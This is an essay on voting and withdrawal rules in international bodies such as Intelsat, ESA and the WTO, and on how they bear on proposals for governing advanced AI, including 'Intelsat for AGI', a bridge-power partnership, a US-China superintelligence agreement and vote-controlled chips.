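Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites, limited newcomers to a combined 17% of the votes, so the United States would always keep at least 50.5%. On 14 kinds of important decision, if the members couldn't all agree, a proposal needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including the budget and satellite launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days. The United States could reach that figure without any European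 votes, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not prevent it.

A new agreement in 1973 capped the American share of Intelsat at 40%, however much the United States used the system. It also let the board pass an important decision with either two thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three of its members, whatever their shares. Under the second rule, the largest member couldn't block a nearly unanimous board. In the invented body, a similar rule might let any four of the five members pass a proposal. Northland would lose its veto, but it might then be less willing to pay 40% of the bill.

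A body can lose potential members by either adopting or rejecting weighted voting. The United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted votes. In the 1960s and 1970s, many developing countries campaigned against weighted voting because it left them with little influence. Forethought tentatively suggests that Western allies would accept weighted voting in a joint AI project, citing Britain and the Netherlands, which joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with only about 3% and 1% of the votes. But both countries were minor investors in a bank, and they might want more say over a technology their armed forces depend on.

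### Leaving, and who pays afterwards

A government may accept majority decisions more readily if it can leave when a project becomes too expensive. Under ESA's convention, a country can withdraw from an optional programme that runs more than 20% over its agreed budget. It keeps the rights it has already earned. It must still pay its share of contracts that the participants had approved, but it has no further duties to the programme.

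Suppose the members of the invented body use a similar rule for a €100 million project, with the contributions in the table above. The expected cost then rises to €125 million, and Alder leaves when the members have approved contracts worth €40 million. Alder owes a quarter of those contracts, or €10 million. The other four must cover the remaining €85 million as well as their own shares of the first €40 million. Northland's total bill is about €61.3 million, compared with €50 million if Alder had stayed. Southland's rises from €12.5 million to about €15.3 million, so it may decide to leave too.

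The members can reduce this danger by making the leaver pay more. ESA's participants may agree unanimously at the start that a withdrawing country still owes its full share of the original budget. Alder would then pay €25 million and Northland about €53.3 million. This protects the members that stay, but a government that has to promise so much in advance may not join.

Members can also pressure a holdout by using their right to leave. When some governments objected to new trade rules in the early 1990s, the leading trading powers left the existing agreement together and founded the WTO. The objectors could join the new organisation on its terms or lose the benefits of the old agreement. They joined, though some complained of coercion.

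This tactic gets around a rule that all members must accept an amendment, but it works only for members that the others can't do without. If Southland and Cedar, with 20% of the money, left the invented body to found a new one, the other three would probably let them go.

### Four proposals for governing advanced AI

Proposals for international control of AI have used some of the same devices. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that democratic countries jointly build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. He models the project on Intelsat.

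*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong AI researchers but too little money and computing power to compete alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments stop the development of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans, until it is safe. Other researchers would build the rules into AI chips, so that the chips would not run forbidden work.

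| | "Intelsat for AGI" | Bridge-power partnership | Superintelligence agreement | Rules built into chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins? | The US and eight allies as founders; other countries can invest | Mid-sized countries with AI industries | The US and China first, then as many countries as possible | Governments that approve the rules, and everyone who uses the chips |
| Who can block? | The US, on major decisions | The founders would decide | The US or China | Any group large enough to leave a change without the approvals it needs |
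| How does it grow? | New members buy shares | Others join as research partners or members | More countries accept the limits; the council can add members | More users buy the chips |
| What does a refuser lose? | Votes and access to the best chips | Cheap, guaranteed access to the joint models | Access to AI chips | The use of those chips |

### Would the United States control "Intelsat for AGI"?

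Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes. The other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would together hold 15% of the shares. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which includes those that haven't trained very large models without permission. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%.

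Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, need two thirds of the vote. The United States could block any of these but couldn't pass one alone. The nine founders together would have 67%, just enough. If Germany refused, the other eight would probably need votes from countries outside the founding group.

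The draft treaty may contain a loophole, however. Companies can buy some of the 23%, but their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all 23% and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, and could make even major decisions alone. In his summary of the plan, MacAskill also requires two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree. That would close the loophole, but the draft treaty doesn't include this condition.

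The plan makes it easier to admit a country than to exclude one. Excluding a country that is willing to invest and follow the rules is a major decision, so it needs a two-thirds majority. The United States could therefore block a vote to exclude China, but it could not exclude China by itself. American politicians who accept the rest of the plan might well object to that limit.

One objection to MacAskill's plan is that the largest investor would dominate. He agrees that the plan underrepresents most of the world's population, but says it may be the best feasible option because the project needs the United States, which he assumes would not join on weaker terms. If American companies or the American government would otherwise build AGI alone, America's allies would have even less influence.

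That reply gives the allies a reason to negotiate, but not to accept 15% straight away. The Netherlands and Japan supply equipment that chip factories need, and MacAskill lists threats to withhold such supplies among the ways to persuade the United States to join. He also treats the arrangement as temporary, and the members would agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members reduced the American share when they negotiated permanent terms, but a country that already had AGI might need its allies much less.

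As another protection for the founders, their leaders would all have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. A founder that could use the switches alone would have a veto far stronger than its votes. MacAskill thinks the United States might reject this, and suggests that each founder could instead own part of the computing equipment and be able to destroy only that part. Forethought describes the plan as work in progress, and MacAskill has become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable.

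### Can the bridge powers build something large enough?

Abecassis and colleagues leave the United States and China out of their partnership, which keeps either from dominating it. But the members would start far behind both countries. By the paper's figures, in October 2025 the United States had AI computing capacity equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and China had about 231,000. The other G7 countries together had 79,000, less than a thirteenth of the American total.

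Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partnership doesn't need to match American spending, because its members could share the cost of training a few general models and concentrate on areas where new methods matter more than scale, such as reliability. They point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which built models not far behind the best for less money. They also found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

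The figure for researchers includes people who left for American companies and may not want to return, so it is less encouraging than it looks. The timetable was also optimistic, since Abecassis and colleagues expected five European gigafactories by 2027 and construction is now due to begin that year. The cost may be higher too. They project a cost of about $1.1 billion for the most expensive training run of 2026, but note that Anthropic's chief executive had predicted $5–10 billion.

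Still, the members could benefit without building a leading model. Hospitals, tax offices and armies might find it worthwhile to have a slightly weaker model that no foreign government could switch off. Lack of scale is therefore a stronger argument against promising a leading model than against the partnership itself.

Abecassis and colleagues want fast decisions and managers who can act independently, but leave the voting rule to the founding members. The partnership could follow ESA's example by letting countries opt into each new generation of models and withdraw if it runs well over budget. The United States could still cripple the project without joining it, because the partnership, like the EU's gigafactories, would depend on American chips.

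### A council of two rivals

The draft agreement on superintelligence bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit that some existing models exceed. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations, inspectors from both the United States and China must be present and approve in writing. Either government could therefore stop a project in a third country that had no vote.

An executive council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would track chips and propose changes to the limits, but each council member could veto that body's decisions. Scher and colleagues expect the council to add other powerful countries if necessary, and each new member would also have a veto.

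Two rival governments might easily deadlock, but Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can act faster than a large one, and that the technical body doesn't have to wait for it in an emergency. The body's director-general can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research if delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days and the old rule returns unless the council approves it, whereas under approval by silence the change would stand if the two governments did nothing.

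For most decisions, deadlock would leave the existing limits in place, but a fixed limit can become weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability to a third every year. If that continued through two years of deadlock on the council, developers could use a permitted training run to build a model that today would require nine times the limit. The agreement would restrict research to slow this progress, but the restrictions might not stop it.

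Deadlock could also stop the agreement from working at all. The council must agree on the budget and appoint the director-general, so either country could block the appointment and leave nobody to use the emergency power. The United States blocked the appointment of WTO appeal judges in much the same way.

### Chips that obey a vote

Researchers call one version of built-in rules "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". The chip, or a secure device attached to it, would check what the user was doing and block work that broke the current rules. It would accept a change to the rules only if enough approvers had signed the change with their secret digital keys.

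Suppose ten governments each hold a key and a change needs seven signatures. Any four governments can then block the change. If the approvers can't agree on new rules when the old ones expire, the chip returns to a baseline ruleset that everyone knew about when they bought it, so a deadlock wouldn't switch off a hospital's computers.

Under a strict baseline, users lose some freedom when an agreement expires, which gives cautious governments a reason not to sign. Governments with ambitious AI companies have a reason not to sign if the baseline is permissive.

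The baseline is also the design's main way to reassure governments that don't want others to control their chips. It helps a government that fears a deadlock, but it doesn't protect one that the others outvote. If seven of the ten governments approve a new limit, it also binds the other three, even if their armies use the chips. The approvers could agree from the start that some rules can never change, or that changes never apply to chips already sold. A powerful country might still insist that its signature always be among the seven, which would restore its veto.

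These chips could make an outvoted government comply without a court or inspectors, which would weaken Maggi and Morelli's case for unanimity. But some governments would probably find majority rule harder to accept, because they could no longer quietly ignore a vote they lost.

This assumes that the chips' owners can't defeat the controls. Scher and colleagues think remote checks on chips are at an early stage, and warn that owners could evade them if nobody knew where the chips were. They would therefore begin by sending inspectors to data centres. A country that refused to buy controlled chips could try to make its own, as China is already doing, or keep using older ones.
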